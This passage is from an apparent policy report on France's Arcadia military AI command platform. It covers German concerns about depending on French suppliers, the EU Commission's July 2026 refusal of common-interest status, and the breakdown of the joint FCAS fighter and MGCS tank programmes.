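| Engineers' access to secret data | Remains | Remains | Remains, with staff whom Germany can vet |
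| Cost of moving the data model | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| American chips | Remains | Remains | Remains |

EU membership makes a difference when authorities order a company to hand over data. Since August 2026 an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let judicial authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data for a criminal case. If the provider stores the data for a public authority, however, only that authority's own country can issue the order. A French judge could not use the regulation to obtain the Bundeswehr's database from a French hosting company. The American CLOUD Act is otherwise similar but has no such exemption for allied armies.

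EU law would give the Bundeswehr little protection if a French intelligence service wanted to read German data on a French company's servers, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Germany would have to prevent such spying by hosting the data itself, just as it would with an American supplier.

A 2009 EU directive simplified the transfer of military goods between member states, but governments still issue the licences and can suspend or withdraw them to protect their essential security interests. Vautrin has designated defence AI as such an interest. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the reason was strategic urgency, since France must be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. Nothing suggests that Paris had Germany in mind, but the decision strengthens the legal case for putting French needs first if the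 two countries' interests diverge.

The DGA's plan to divide Arcadia among several suppliers protects an army against a company that raises its prices or neglects its product, but offers little protection against the French government, which could give all the French suppliers the same order. The French state also owns about a quarter of Thales.

### Is Paris as risky as Washington?

The argument is weakest in its claim that the two dependences are about equally bad. France has done nothing comparable to Washington's restrictions on AI models or Donald Trump's threats to leave NATO. It also shares a currency, a market and a mutual-defence obligation with Germany, so disabling the German army's software would immediately harm France.

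But an army keeps its command software for decades, and governments change in that time. France elects a new president in the spring of 2027, months before Arcadia is due to enter service. Marine Le Pen, the runner-up in the 2022 election, promised that year to end joint arms programmes with Germany. A president with the same policy could stop paying for features that only Germany wanted, even if no country lost access to the software.

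Germany itself has shown that a European government will use this kind of power. It stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, which held up British and French sales of weapons with German parts. Berlin was targeting Saudi Arabia, not an ally's own forces, but Britain and France learned that one German component could stop a whole delivery.

"Replace" is also slightly the wrong word. NATO would keep Maven, and German officers at its headquarters would go on using it, so Arcadia would add a French dependence while part of the American one remained. Whether that makes Germany safer depends on how it uses the two systems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 2% chance in any year of becoming unavailable, and that the two failures are independent. If a German headquarters needs both, Arcadia for its own troops and Maven for NATO's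 orders, the chance that at least one fails is:

$$1 - 0.98^2 \approx 4\%$$

If either system could take over the other's work, both would have to fail at once:

$$0.02^2 = 0.04\%$$

A second supplier nearly doubles the risk in the first arrangement and cuts it to a fiftieth in the second. Germany would get this reduction only if its staff trained on both systems and both systems held current data. The same calculation applies to a German platform used alongside Maven.

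### Would a German platform be safer?

The cloud company ayedo's *A "German Hyperscaler" Won't Solve Your Problem* argues that a German supplier with the same proprietary formats and the same control over operations would only shift the dependence. ayedo considers customers sovereign when they can move, copy or develop their systems without redesigning them. It sells services that are supposed to make this possible, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument still holds for much of the table, because a Munich company that kept its source code secret could raise its prices as easily as one in Paris or Denver.

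One large advantage of a German supplier is that the German government can compel it. Berlin can block its sale to a foreign buyer, vet its staff and, in a state of defence, requisition goods and services under emergency laws. It has no such power over a French company, and the French government could requisition the same engineers first. This advantage supports the last step of the officials' argument on cutoffs and takeovers, but not on price, code or data formats.

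For those forms of dependence, the contract matters more than the supplier's nationality. Helsing has already handed over the source code of its combat-cloud software, and Germany could ask the French suppliers for the same. If they agreed, a German Arcadia might leave the Bundeswehr less dependent than a German product bought on ordinary commercial terms.

If Germany later offered its platform to the Netherlands or Poland, officials there could raise the same objection as Berlin, that they would be exchanging an American supplier for a German one.

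### German agencies already choose French AI

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, has reportedly rejected Palantir in favour of French software for some of its most sensitive work. The Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcasters NDR and WDR reported in May 2026 that it had chosen ChapsVision's ArgonOS. Neither the BfV nor the company confirmed this, according to DW. The choice would fit the agency's plan to concentrate on European alternatives, which its president, Sinan Selen, announced in December, according to Startmag.

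ArgonOS would handle public information and material from several classified databases, according to Militarnyi's *German Intelligence Agency Selects French Software ChapsVision for Data Analysis*. The system cannot go into full use until Germany reforms its intelligence law. The planned reform would widen the BfV's digital powers, make it easier to share data with the police and change how long the agency may keep personal data, according to Politico's *Germany's spy agency picks French AI firm over Palantir*. The BfV has therefore accepted a French supplier in principle, but has no experience yet of relying on one in daily use.

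The DGSI announced its own move to ArgonOS a month later, only six months after renewing Palantir's contract, as TNW noted. Both agencies will depend on ChapsVision, but each has its own contract and doesn't need the other's permission. If the BfV dislikes the next version, it can complain to the company or look for another supplier.

Adopting Arcadia would reduce a country's freedom, because Arcadia is a programme of the French armed forces and the DGA decides what the suppliers build and in what order. Germany could buy Arcadia and still have no say in whether the next update served a German armoured brigade or a French aircraft carrier. Becoming a partner in the programme could give it a say, but it would then have to negotiate changes with Paris.

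The second case involves Mistral AI. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, the French and German governments announced a plan with Mistral and SAP, Germany's largest software company, to bring AI into public administration. They intended to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026. The plan combines Mistral's models with SAP's business software, which handles tasks such as accounting.

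Berlin thus accepted a French language model from one of the companies its officials later listed as a problem. In that plan, though, a German company supplies the underlying platform, and a language model is one of the easier parts to replace. The plan also makes the dependence mutual, because the French administration would use SAP's software. No public description of Arcadia includes a comparable role for a German company.

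The two cases show that Germany does not reject French AI in general, but they also make it hard to identify a single German policy. Police forces in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia use a limited version of Palantir's Gotham software, according to Euronews, and Politico reported that the interior ministry was considering Palantir for federal police as well. The government may buy American software for its police while its military officials warn against French software, so either it is weighing each purchase separately or its ministries disagree.

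### Why a command system is harder to share

When software fails, an intelligence analyst can usually wait a day, search the old databases one by one and still finish the report, but a brigade commander may have only minutes. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, close to Russian and Belarusian territory. If its command software failed during an attack, people could die before engineers diagnosed the fault.

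In such a war France could let Germany down without being hostile. Both armies would probably be fighting and might report the same fault at the same time. A French company with too few engineers would be under pressure to help French units first. The Bundeswehr could guard against this only by training people to repair the system without the company's help, and they would need the source code.

France marks some documents *Spécial France*, which bars foreigners from seeing them even if they hold a security clearance. If the DGA applied that marking to parts of Arcadia's code or manuals, German technicians could run the program but not fully inspect it. The BfV may face a similar problem with ArgonOS, but the company that makes it, ChapsVision, has a commercial reason to be accommodating because it wants foreign customers.

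As a command system, Arcadia would also reach further into an organisation than ArgonOS, which serves analysts in one agency. It would connect units, sensors and eventually weapons, and its rules would determine which reports reach a commander and who must approve a strike. German and French forces differ on such rules, partly because the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad and often attaches limits. If German software staff could not write those limits into Arcadia themselves, they would have to ask French engineers to do it.

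Military staffs can also become dependent on software through habit. In *La capture silencieuse*, an essay on how decision software takes over military staffs, the French colonel Bruno de San Nicolas gives commanders questions to test themselves. These include whether their teams could plan a complex manoeuvre on a paper map within 30 minutes if the system failed, and whether the screen's refresh rate sets the pace of their decisions more than their strategic aims do. A staff that fails this test depends on its software, whether it uses Maven, Arcadia or a German platform, and the remedy is regular practice without the system.

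### The French reply

Paris has not answered the notes directly, but its general case for Arcadia partly answers them. Vautrin told the Senate that the system would meet NATO standards and offer an interoperable alternative to Maven. This addresses a fear that Arcadia would isolate German forces, but not the fear of dependence, because a system that exchanges data with every ally may still need French engineers to repair it.

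Justel's promise of a system without an exclusive owner addresses the German concern more directly. If the DGA published the interfaces and opened the contracts to foreign companies, German firms could supply parts, and the Bundeswehr could replace French components it disliked. So far this is only an intention, and none of the companies Justel named in the same month is German-led.

France could also argue that if two armies each develop a system, they will divide Europe's engineers and may take longer to catch up with Maven. Berlin has to show that its own platform is worth these drawbacks.

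Paris will find it hard to call Berlin's concern unreasonable, because French leaders justify their own purchases in similar terms. "We must use our own AI models," Prime Minister Lecornu said of the DGSI's move, according to TRT World. A German minister could give the same reason for refusing Arcadia. French companies have made similar arguments for years. Mistral tells European customers that a foreign supplier can switch off their AI models, and Airbus has begun moving critical programs from Amazon's cloud to a French one, TNW noted.

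### Who is protecting whose industry?

Critics regularly accuse Germany of favouring its own arms makers, and German officials see French appeals to European sovereignty as marketing for French firms, according to TNW. There is some evidence for both charges.

Some of the evidence that Germany favors German products comes from the officials' own list. They counted Airbus as French, although Berlin treats it as a German champion in other disputes, and this made Arcadia look more foreign than it is. Most of the companies in the Bundeswehr's September survey were also German. But a government determined to buy only German products would be unlikely to have made ChapsVision a finalist in April, and Germany was still considering other European products in November, according to The Jerusalem Post.

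RSIS (2026) concludes that Paris is developing military AI partly to become an alternative supplier for countries caught between the United States and China. ChapsVision, which has contracts with several French ministries, expects those deals to speed up its talks with other European governments, and its chief executive wants it to become "a European champion", according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). These commercial aims are legitimate, and a French company can be a good European supplier, but calling a French product European obscures who controls it. Rommen described Arcadia both as developed with French firms and as a European response to Maven. Both descriptions are true, but a German buyer can tell only from the first who would control the updates. The European Commission has declined to recognise Arcadia as a project of common European interest.

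German officials may be right that France could withhold a licence, even if they also want to protect jobs in Munich. Likewise, Europe may need a working system soon, as French ministers argue, even if those ministers also want to help Thales.

A concrete French offer would reveal more about both governments than their accusations do. The DGA could offer Germany the source code with a right to change it, joint ownership of the data model, a German supplier for one of the central layers and a commitment not to withdraw the export licence in a crisis, though no such offer is public. These terms would answer most of the objections in the notes, and if Berlin still refused, the charge of protectionism would be much more convincing. If Paris would not offer them, German officials would have good reason to treat Arcadia as a French product for sale.

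## Why the European Commission declined to fund Arcadia

France wanted the EU to recognise Arcadia as a European Defence Project of Common Interest, a status that makes multinational defence projects eligible for EU grants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, turned Arcadia down on 3 July 2026, two weeks before Merz and Macron named it in their declaration. The Commission found that the project had unclear objectives, was not yet mature and did not include a wide enough range of companies. France can apply again.

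### How a project gets the status

The status comes from the regulation behind the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), which offers €1.5 billion in grants for 2026 and 2027. Under Article 35 of the text published by the Council of the EU, only governments can propose a project, and at least four member states must take part. The Commission consults all the member states, takes advice from the EU's foreign-policy chief and the European Defence Agency, and checks each proposal against eight criteria. It then recommends a list of projects to the Council, where national ministers decide by qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

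Ministers therefore make the final decision, but they can act only on a proposal from the Commission. On 28 September they adopted a list of five projects, according to the Council of the EU's *European defence industry* (2026), and Arcadia was not among them.

A project with the status can receive EU grants for up to 100% of its eligible costs. For an ordinary joint purchase of weapons, the limit is 15% of the contract's value, or 25% in some cases. The money goes to governments, not directly to companies such as Thales. Governments may also treat a project's new factories as being of overriding public interest, which helps them meet or obtain exceptions to environmental rules, but this is of little use to a software project.

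In practice, the grants cannot cover close to 100% of the projects' costs. The Commission has set aside €325 million for all such projects together, according to its *EDIP* (2026). The Commission estimates that the five chosen projects will cost about €190 billion in total by 2036, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU Commission proposes five joint defence projects*. EDIP would therefore pay less than €2 of every €1,000. Larger sums may follow, because the Council expects these first grants to lay the groundwork for money from the planned European Competitiveness Fund, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026).

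The status may matter more to France as a label. French officials already present Arcadia to allies as European, and with the status they could cite a decision by EU governments to support that claim.

### Arcadia against the eight criteria

A project has to meet all eight criteria. The table compares each with what is publicly known about Arcadia.

| The project must | How Arcadia compares |
|---|---|
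| Strengthen Europe's defence industry, for example through cross-border work, a less divided market and fewer outside dependencies | Partly. It would reduce reliance on Palantir, but most of its known partners are French |
| Develop military capabilities that the EU considers critical | Probably. The Commission accepts that it is relevant to Europe's readiness |
| Take account of existing EU defence cooperation | Unknown |
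| Take account of NATO's work | Probably. It is meant to follow NATO standards, and France entered it in a NATO test in June |
| Involve at least four member states and give all the others, Ukraine and associated countries such as Norway a genuine chance to join | Unclear. The Commission does not name the countries behind the bid |
| Benefit a wider part of the EU | Only if other armies adopt it or can use parts of it |
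| Be particularly large, or tackle a considerable technological or financial risk | Probably. La Lettre describes a multi-billion-euro programme |
| Bring benefits that outweigh its costs | Impossible to judge without a budget or measured results |

Arcadia was one of four bids that the European Commission turned down, out of nine that governments had submitted by 29 May. The other three were for robotic combat units, artillery and a shared European store of defence data for AI. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) gives one joint explanation for the four rejections. The Commission found that the bids did "not yet fully comply" with the criteria because they described their objectives too vaguely and were not mature enough. Maturity included, among other things, their ambition to bring together "the diversity of relevant industrial players and solutions".

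The Commission gave one explanation for all four bids, so it is unclear which fault counted most against Arcadia. It did not mention a lack of member states. Arcadia may have had the four it needed, or the Commission could have left that problem out of a general explanation.

The eight criteria do not include clear objectives or maturity, and one favours projects that tackle a considerable technological risk, which are rarely mature. France could object on these grounds. The Commission would probably answer that officials cannot check whether a project benefits most of the EU, or is worth its cost, until its sponsors explain what they intend to build and for whom. That answer is reasonable, because a technically risky project can still have a precise plan.

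The Commission also said it had checked that every member state knew about the emerging projects and had a chance to take part. Germany therefore probably had an opportunity to join the Arcadia bid in the spring, but its response is not public.

### The lost €3.3 million

According to TNW, German officials wrote in leaked notes that Brussels had first earmarked €3.3 million in EU grants for Arcadia. The Commission then concluded that the project did not meet the criteria, and France tried unsuccessfully to keep the money. The officials wrote that the decision was "as expected, criticized in particular by France". The words "in particular" suggest that at least one other government complained, perhaps a sponsor of another rejected project.

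The loss of the grant is harder to explain than the loss of the status. In its July proposal, the European Commission wrote that all four rejected projects showed "solid potential" and might still receive EDIP money for further development. A €3.3 million grant would suit that purpose. TNW does not say when the grant was earmarked, so France may have lost an earlier grant and still be able to apply for development money. Alternatively, the Commission may have offered development money in July and later withdrawn it.

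Either way, the sum hardly affects Arcadia's budget. It is about 1% of the €325 million pot and less than the roughly €3.6 million that France's defence digital commissariat spends on purchases each day.

### "Too French"

In October, La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported more bluntly that Arcadia had "for the time being" been judged too typically French, while the chosen projects included around ten manufacturers from several countries. The French version has *trop franco-français*, an idiom for something that concerns only the French.

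La Lettre's explanation fits the Commission's remark about the diversity of companies, but it is narrower. If La Lettre is right, France could solve the problem by adding foreign suppliers. By the Commission's account, France would also have to explain the project's purpose more clearly.

The July proposal lists countries but no companies, so it cannot confirm the figure of ten manufacturers. It does show that the chosen projects had broad support from governments.

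| Chosen project | Countries taking part | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defence against drones | 28 | €3.5–5 billion by 2033 |
| Maritime and seabed defence | 17 | €43–72 billion by 2045 |
| Military space systems | 16 | Up to €24 billion by 2034 |
| Linked air and missile defence | 16 | €55–80 billion by 2040 |
| Eastern Flank Watch, for the EU's eastern border | 15 | €60–100 billion by 2036 |

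The counts include Norway and, in every project except space, Ukraine. Germany was in all five projects and France in all but Eastern Flank Watch. Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 28 participants for the list that ministers adopted, so at least three projects had gained members since July.

A bid legally needs at least four member states, but even the smallest successful bid had far more. This suggests that a bid from France and three neighbours would look weak beside the others. It does not prove that Arcadia lost because it had too few countries, since the membership of the four rejected bids is unknown.

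The Commission may also have valued a project's breadth more than its clarity. Eastern Flank Watch covers ground combat, drones, command and reconnaissance systems, obstacles to slow an invader, troop transport and air defence. In July, estimates of its cost ranged from €60 billion to €100 billion. Arcadia's objectives were probably not much vaguer than that, but a proper comparison would require seeing its bid.

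### A judgement on paper

The Commission assessed written proposals from governments. None of the eight criteria requires a trial of the product, and the Commission did not report holding one. Its decision is therefore not evidence that Arcadia fuses data less well than Maven or the German candidates. The Commission used the word "maturity" about artillery as well as Arcadia and linked it to the range of companies, so the word may not be a criticism of unfinished software.

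TNW took the July refusal as an important signal, because a project promoted as Europe's sovereign answer to an American company "could not clear Europe's own bar". That is fair, but it omits that the Commission encouraged all four rejected projects to mature and try again, which suggests it thought they were close to qualifying.

The decision gives some support to German officials' objection that Arcadia's suppliers were all French. The Commission, which has no rival platform to sell, also found the range of companies too narrow. But it may not have reached that view independently, because the regulation obliges it to consult member states and take their views into account. German officials may have raised the same objection with the Commission before they wrote about it in Berlin.

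The refusal matters to an army considering Arcadia mainly because it leaves France in control. In an EU project, participating states must report jointly to the Commission every year, and the Council can withdraw the project's EU status if it stops meeting the criteria. Arcadia has no such outside check. Even if it had EU status, an army would still need its own contract for the source code and the data model, because the status gives participants no right to either.

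### What France would have to change

France would first have to define the project more precisely. The Commission listed the bid under the title "Multi Domain Operation Platform systems", which could mean at least three things: partner countries might buy Arcadia whole, take only some of its layers, or build their own systems on a common data model. Each option would need a different budget and bring different benefits to the rest of the EU. A stronger application would choose one option and list what each country would contribute, receive and pay.

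France would also have to give foreign companies a substantial share of the work. Article 35 sets no minimum, but the regulation's rules for ordinary joint purchases treat suppliers as widely distributed if more than 20% of the product's value comes from outside the main contractor's country. By that measure, a €2 billion programme would need more than €400 million of work outside France, far more than a few foreign subcontractors would get for testing the software.

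The DGA is due to award its first contracts this month. If it gives the central layers to French companies, the next application will probably meet the same objection, but waiting for foreign partners may make it miss its mid-2027 deadline for a first version. It could bring in a foreign supplier without much delay by awarding the data layer to Denmark's Systematic, because the company's SitaWare software already exists.

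The EU procedure is also slow. The Commission opened the last call on 16 February and ministers decided on 28 September, more than seven months later. If a new call opened in January 2027 and took as long, Arcadia could not get the status before August, after the first version is due. EDIP's funding period ends in December 2027. A second application would do little to pay for the first version, and would make more sense as preparation for later versions and the Competitiveness Fund.

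Vautrin has designated defence AI an essential security interest. The more France uses that designation to favour French bidders, the harder it will be to show that Arcadia serves European industry as a whole.

### What German participation would be worth

France does not legally need Germany. Belgium, Greece and the Netherlands, for example, would be enough to bring the number of member states to four. But Germany would help most with the criteria on which Arcadia looks weakest.

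One aim of the regulation is to make Europe's defence market less fragmented. As long as Germany is building a rival platform, Arcadia is one of several national systems, and an EU grant might help keep the market divided. If Germany took part, France could argue that two of the EU's largest armies were avoiding duplicate work. Putting a German company in charge of a central layer would also largely answer the complaint that the project is too French.

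Germany's vote would be useful too, because France would need the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and Germany has about 19%. Without Germany, France would need governments representing about four fifths of the remaining population. It could find them, but a few other doubtful governments would be enough to block the project.

If Germany paid a quarter of a €2 billion programme, its €500 million share would be about 150 times the EU grant that France did not get.

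In return, France would have to give up some control. Germany would expect a share of the work and a say over the design. As a founding participant, Germany could also block any country from joining later, because the regulation requires the consent of every member state already in the project. If Germany applied after the project had started, France could veto its entry.

The two governments could also submit a different project from the one that failed. In July they agreed to study a digital backbone, which could be a data layer shared by Arcadia and the German platform, among other systems. Such a bid would have a clearer purpose and include companies from both countries, and Germany could support it without buying Arcadia.

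## Who led earlier Franco-German weapons programmes, and how they ended

If Germany joined Arcadia, or built a common data layer with France, the two governments would have to agree who leads. They failed to do so in their two largest joint weapons programmes. In June 2026 they gave up on a joint fighter aircraft after nine years, and by October little remained of their joint tank programme except shared research. Some earlier cooperation went better, mostly where each country kept its own system.

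### How partners settle who leads

A joint programme can have a single lead company that designs the whole weapon and picks subcontractors for their skill. Éric Trappier, who runs the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, favours this "best athlete" model, according to *The Restructuring of FCAS*, a policy brief from the German think tank DGAP (Archambault, 2026). A single leader can decide quickly, but its partners may spend years making parts to someone else's design and end up unable to design an aircraft themselves.

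Governments usually prefer to tie workshare, the division of a programme's tasks, to how much each country pays. A country that pays a third of the cost gets a third of the work, even if its companies have less experience in that work. If every partner must also approve each major decision, any of them can stop the programme.

Companies can avoid some of these arguments by dividing the product in advance. For the joint fighter's engine, France's Safran and Germany's MTU Aero Engines founded an equally owned joint venture, in which MTU took the front of the engine and Safran the rear.

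Companies also dispute who owns the designs, both those they bring to the programme and those it creates. A partner that receives only finished parts cannot upgrade them alone, but a company that shares its existing designs may help a competitor. Berlin would face the same conflict over Arcadia's source code.

The partners can also disagree over exports, because one government may block the sale of parts made on its territory to a buyer the other accepts. In a 2019 agreement, France and Germany promised not to block each other's exports of jointly developed weapons unless a sale would harm their direct interests or national security. That exception is broad enough to worry a company that depends on exports, such as Dassault.

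### The Future Combat Air System

President Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the fighter project on 13 July 2017, and Macron called it a "revolution", according to AFP's *Paris, Berlin to develop European fighter jet system* (2017). The aircraft was to replace France's Rafale and Germany's Eurofighter from about 2040. Spain joined in 2019. The whole Future Combat Air System (FCAS) had an estimated cost of €100 billion, and Trappier reckoned the fighter would have taken less than half of that.

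The fighter was one of seven parts. Archambault lists the companies responsible for each:

| Part | Lead | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Dassault | Airbus in Germany and Spain |
| Engine | Safran for design, MTU for services | ITP Aero (Spain) |
| Drones that accompany the fighter | Airbus Germany | MBDA (France), Satnus (Spain) |
| Combat cloud, the shared data network | Airbus Germany | Thales, Indra (Spain) |
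| Sensors | Indra | Thales, a German consortium |
| Simulation | No single lead listed | Dassault, Airbus Germany, Indra |
| Stealth | No single lead listed | Dassault, Airbus in Germany and Spain |

A common plan called Item Zero was supposed to set the objectives for all seven parts and define how they would connect. The partners also wanted every part to enter each new phase of development at the same time, so that the pieces would fit together. This made the programme fragile. If each part had a 90% chance of being ready on time, and delays were independent, the chance that all seven would be ready together was less than half:

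$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%$$

### Dassault against Airbus

The French researcher Jean-Pierre Maulny traces the fighter programme's trouble to its launch. In a note quoted by Tran (2026) in *From Fighter to Cloud*, he wrote that the French and German governments had promised a 50/50 split under French leadership without considering whether it could work. When Spain joined, the shares became thirds. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain on the fighter, so Dassault was officially in charge but had only a third of the work.

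Early in 2022 Trappier disclosed that Dassault had taken its engineers off the project until it could agree terms with Airbus, Janes reported. A political compromise restarted work that year. Archambault thinks that, at best, it delayed the break.

For the next phase, in which the companies were to build and fly a prototype, Dassault demanded 51% of the work. Reports in 2025 put its demand at 80%, which the company denied. If each country paid a third of the cost, German and Spanish companies would have received this much work for each euro their governments paid:

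$$\frac{49}{66.7} \approx €0.73 \text{ at 51\%}, \qquad \frac{20}{66.7} \approx €0.30 \text{ at 80\%}$$

The countries had committed to equal shares within each part of the programme, so they could not make up the difference elsewhere, for instance by giving German and Spanish companies more of the work on the drones or the data network.

Airbus said it accepted Dassault as prime contractor, provided the two companies depended on each other. It wanted them to share technology and management as well as work, while Dassault wanted Airbus as a subcontractor. Noll (2026) writes in *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma* that the quarrel over intellectual property and leadership grew into a fight for future technological dominance.

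Dassault reasonably argued that someone must be able to settle design questions. Its complaint about being outnumbered was weaker because, as Archambault points out, decisions on the fighter needed everyone's agreement, so Airbus could not outvote Dassault.

### Merz and the nuclear-capable jet

In February 2026 Merz said on a podcast that a nuclear-capable jet was "not what we currently need in the German military", according to DW's *Faltering fighter jet deal casts doubt on EU defense plans* (2026). France needs a fighter that can deliver nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needs neither ability.

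Germany wants long range and room inside the fuselage for large missiles, which requires a big airframe, according to Aviation Week's *Europe’s Future Fighter Shifts From Deadlock To Divorce* (2026). Operating from a carrier, however, limits an aircraft's size and weight. In September 2025, eight years after the launch, Trappier told a parliamentary commission that the partners still had not agreed on the fighter's size.

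Merz's objection was valid, but he raised it late. In the French view, Berlin had known about the nuclear and carrier requirements since 2017, and they were for France's national version of the aircraft. Samuel Faure, a specialist in European defence policy at Sciences Po, told DW that having different requirements is never an insurmountable problem "unless political leaders decide that it is".

### The collapse, and who caused it

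Merz and Macron abandoned the joint FCAS fighter at a summit in Montenegro on 5 June 2026, a decision that became public three days later, according to Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years*. Dassault will now develop a French jet alone. German companies led by Airbus have formed an alliance, Team Gen 6, to build a separate one, ideally with foreign partners.

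The German Federal Government blames the companies. It called the outcome an "industrial failure", and Defence Minister Pistorius said the governments were unable to act. Archambault mainly blames the governments, because nobody had forced a decision on what the aircraft was for.

The other parts of FCAS allow a rough comparison with the fighter, since they had the same governments and the same late entry by Spain. Companies cooperated well on the engine, sensors and combat cloud, where each controlled its own share of the work, so weak political direction cannot fully explain the fighter's problems. The fighter was harder to divide, and Dassault saw Airbus as a competitor. However, the successful teams had not yet reached the hardest stage. Early work on an engine or a network needed only general information about the fighter, while a demonstrator would have required much closer integration.

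### What became of the combat cloud

The part of FCAS closest to Arcadia was the combat cloud, which Thales and Airbus, both partners in Arcadia, worked on. Airbus's German branch led that work, but the DGA directs Arcadia. If Germany adopted Arcadia, it would be accepting French leadership in a field it had recently led.

The defence analyst Christian Mölling told DW in February that the cloud mattered more to Germany than the jet, partly because Europeans also depend on America for it. On 10 June Merz proposed making the cloud the centre of Franco-German cooperation and extending it to command and control on land, at sea and in space. The two defence ministers were to outline the new project by July, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says new Franco-German air defence data project to be outlined* (2026).

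Accounts differ on how much of the joint programme survived. Großwald reported that the combat cloud would continue with Airbus, Thales and Indra, and Aviation Week said in June that it was still progressing. Archambault wrote on 1 July that work had largely stopped and that it was "illusory" to speak of continuing parts of the programme, because any new work would have new objectives and perhaps new teams.

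The disagreement was partly about money. Funding for the current phase was due to run out in September, and German and Spanish companies asked for more (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). The companies may have kept their engineers and technology together after the joint contracts lapsed. The governments also had a reason to stress continuity. A European source said that keeping the FCAS name for the cloud and other remaining systems was a way to save face (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*).

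Germany has since gone ahead with its own combat cloud, using Helsing's software. In July, the two governments promised each other only a standard.

### The July standard for joint air combat

In the July declaration, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council promised to define a "European collaborative combat standard" for fighters, the combat drones that fly with them, and smaller drones called remote carriers. The standard would use an open, modular architecture and shared interfaces.

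If a French Rafale detected an enemy radar and a German drone was closer to it, the standard would have to specify how the Rafale reports the radar's position, the time and the likely error, and how the drone checks that the message is genuine. It would also have to specify whether the French pilot can give the drone an order or only send a request to its German controller. France and Germany could then each write their own software, as long as it followed these rules.

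In 2023, before the cancellation, the air chiefs of the FCAS countries adopted a concept of "collaborative" air combat (Machi, *FCAS air chiefs rally around ‘collaborative’ air combat concept*, 2023). Il Foglio's *Macron and Merz are giving it another go* (2026) interprets the July standard as an attempt to preserve the digital part of FCAS. This is plausible because the standard covers the same kinds of aircraft that the combat cloud would have connected. But the governments committed only to exploring common technology, so each may still pay for a separate network.

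A standard does not need one company to lead a whole product, so it avoids the dispute over leadership that ended the fighter programme. But someone still has to write the standard, and German companies would have to adapt if it were based on the data formats that Thales already uses, while French companies would have to adapt if it were based on Helsing's.

Other developments may overtake the work. European companies are developing combat drones faster than governments are funding them, according to Aviation Week's *Europe’s CCA Industry Moves Faster Than Its Clients* (2026), so products may be flying before the two countries agree on the rules. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies To Join The Collaborative* (Newdick, 2026) describes the American air force in Europe's work on links with allied combat drones. Germany is buying American F-35 fighters and will want its drones to work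 with them, so a standard that suited only European aircraft would leave the German air force maintaining two sets of connections.

### The joint tank

France and Germany also agreed in 2017 to develop the Main Ground Combat System (MGCS), a successor to the French Leclerc and German Leopard 2 tanks. Germany was to lead this programme in return for French leadership of the fighter programme. This time, much of the industrial trouble came from the German side.

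The governments had intended the work for KNDS, a company formed by Germany's Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and France's Nexter. Germany then pushed through the inclusion of Rheinmetall, which the French saw as upsetting the balance between the two countries. In 2022 Rheinmetall unveiled its own new tank, the Panther, at a trade fair in Paris. The company was protecting itself against a slow project, but having a finished rival tank also gave it less reason to compromise.

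The two armies also had different needs. Germany wanted heavy protection and firepower for NATO's eastern flank, while France had favoured lighter tanks that aircraft could carry to distant interventions. The French broadcaster BFMTV reported disagreements over the division of work, financing and technology, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *德法又一联合武器项目下马* (2026).

In July the governments reduced the project from one shared vehicle to research on eight areas of technology, including sensors, guns and armour, which each country could use in its own vehicles, according to OSW's *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning* (2026).

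On 8 October General Fabien Mandon, the chief of the French defence staff, told parliament that "the Germans have withdrawn from the project", referring to the MGCS tank project. *After the Fighter, the Tank* (Tran, 2026) reports that Vautrin and Pistorius insisted the next day that it was going ahead. Both statements can be true if the general meant the tank itself and the ministers meant the research. *Paris und Berlin wollen Panzerprojekt MGCS weiter vorantreiben* (dpa-AFX, 2026) says the project may continue in reduced form. *Germany Has Left the MGCS Tank, France's Chief of Defence Staff Says* (Großwald, 2026) reports that France has moved the planned entry into service to the late 2040s and started work on an intermediate tank.

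Officials then discussed a land combat cloud linking the two armies, which specialists saw as a plan B. After both failures, the governments turned to data, which they could still share.

The German government has signed an agreement to buy half of KNDS, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in *German government to acquire a 50% stake in KNDS* (Felstead, 2026). In the July declaration, the two governments described themselves as future co-shareholders with equal rights. Equal ownership can reassure both countries that neither will take over the company, but it did not save the tank programme. KNDS was already half French and half German when Rheinmetall's entry reopened the question of who would do what.

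### Separate fighters and exchanged satellite images

France had left a joint fighter programme before, withdrawing from the Future European Fighter Aircraft in the mid-1980s. The remaining countries turned that project into the Eurofighter, and France built the Rafale with Dassault in charge. Europe paid to develop two similar aircraft, but the case shows that a split need not leave either side without a weapon. Both aircraft entered service and won foreign customers, and they can exchange data in NATO operations.

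The Rafale is also evidence that France can finish a fighter alone, which strengthened Dassault's position in FCAS. Germany has a similar fallback in data-fusion software because it could build on products that Helsing and others already sell.

Dassault and Germany's Dornier developed the Alpha Jet together in the 1970s. France used it as a trainer and Germany as a light attack aircraft. The project was smaller than FCAS, and one basic airframe suited both air forces. Aviation Week overlooks the Alpha Jet when it says that only Britain, with the Jaguar in the 1960s, has built a combat aircraft in partnership with French industry.

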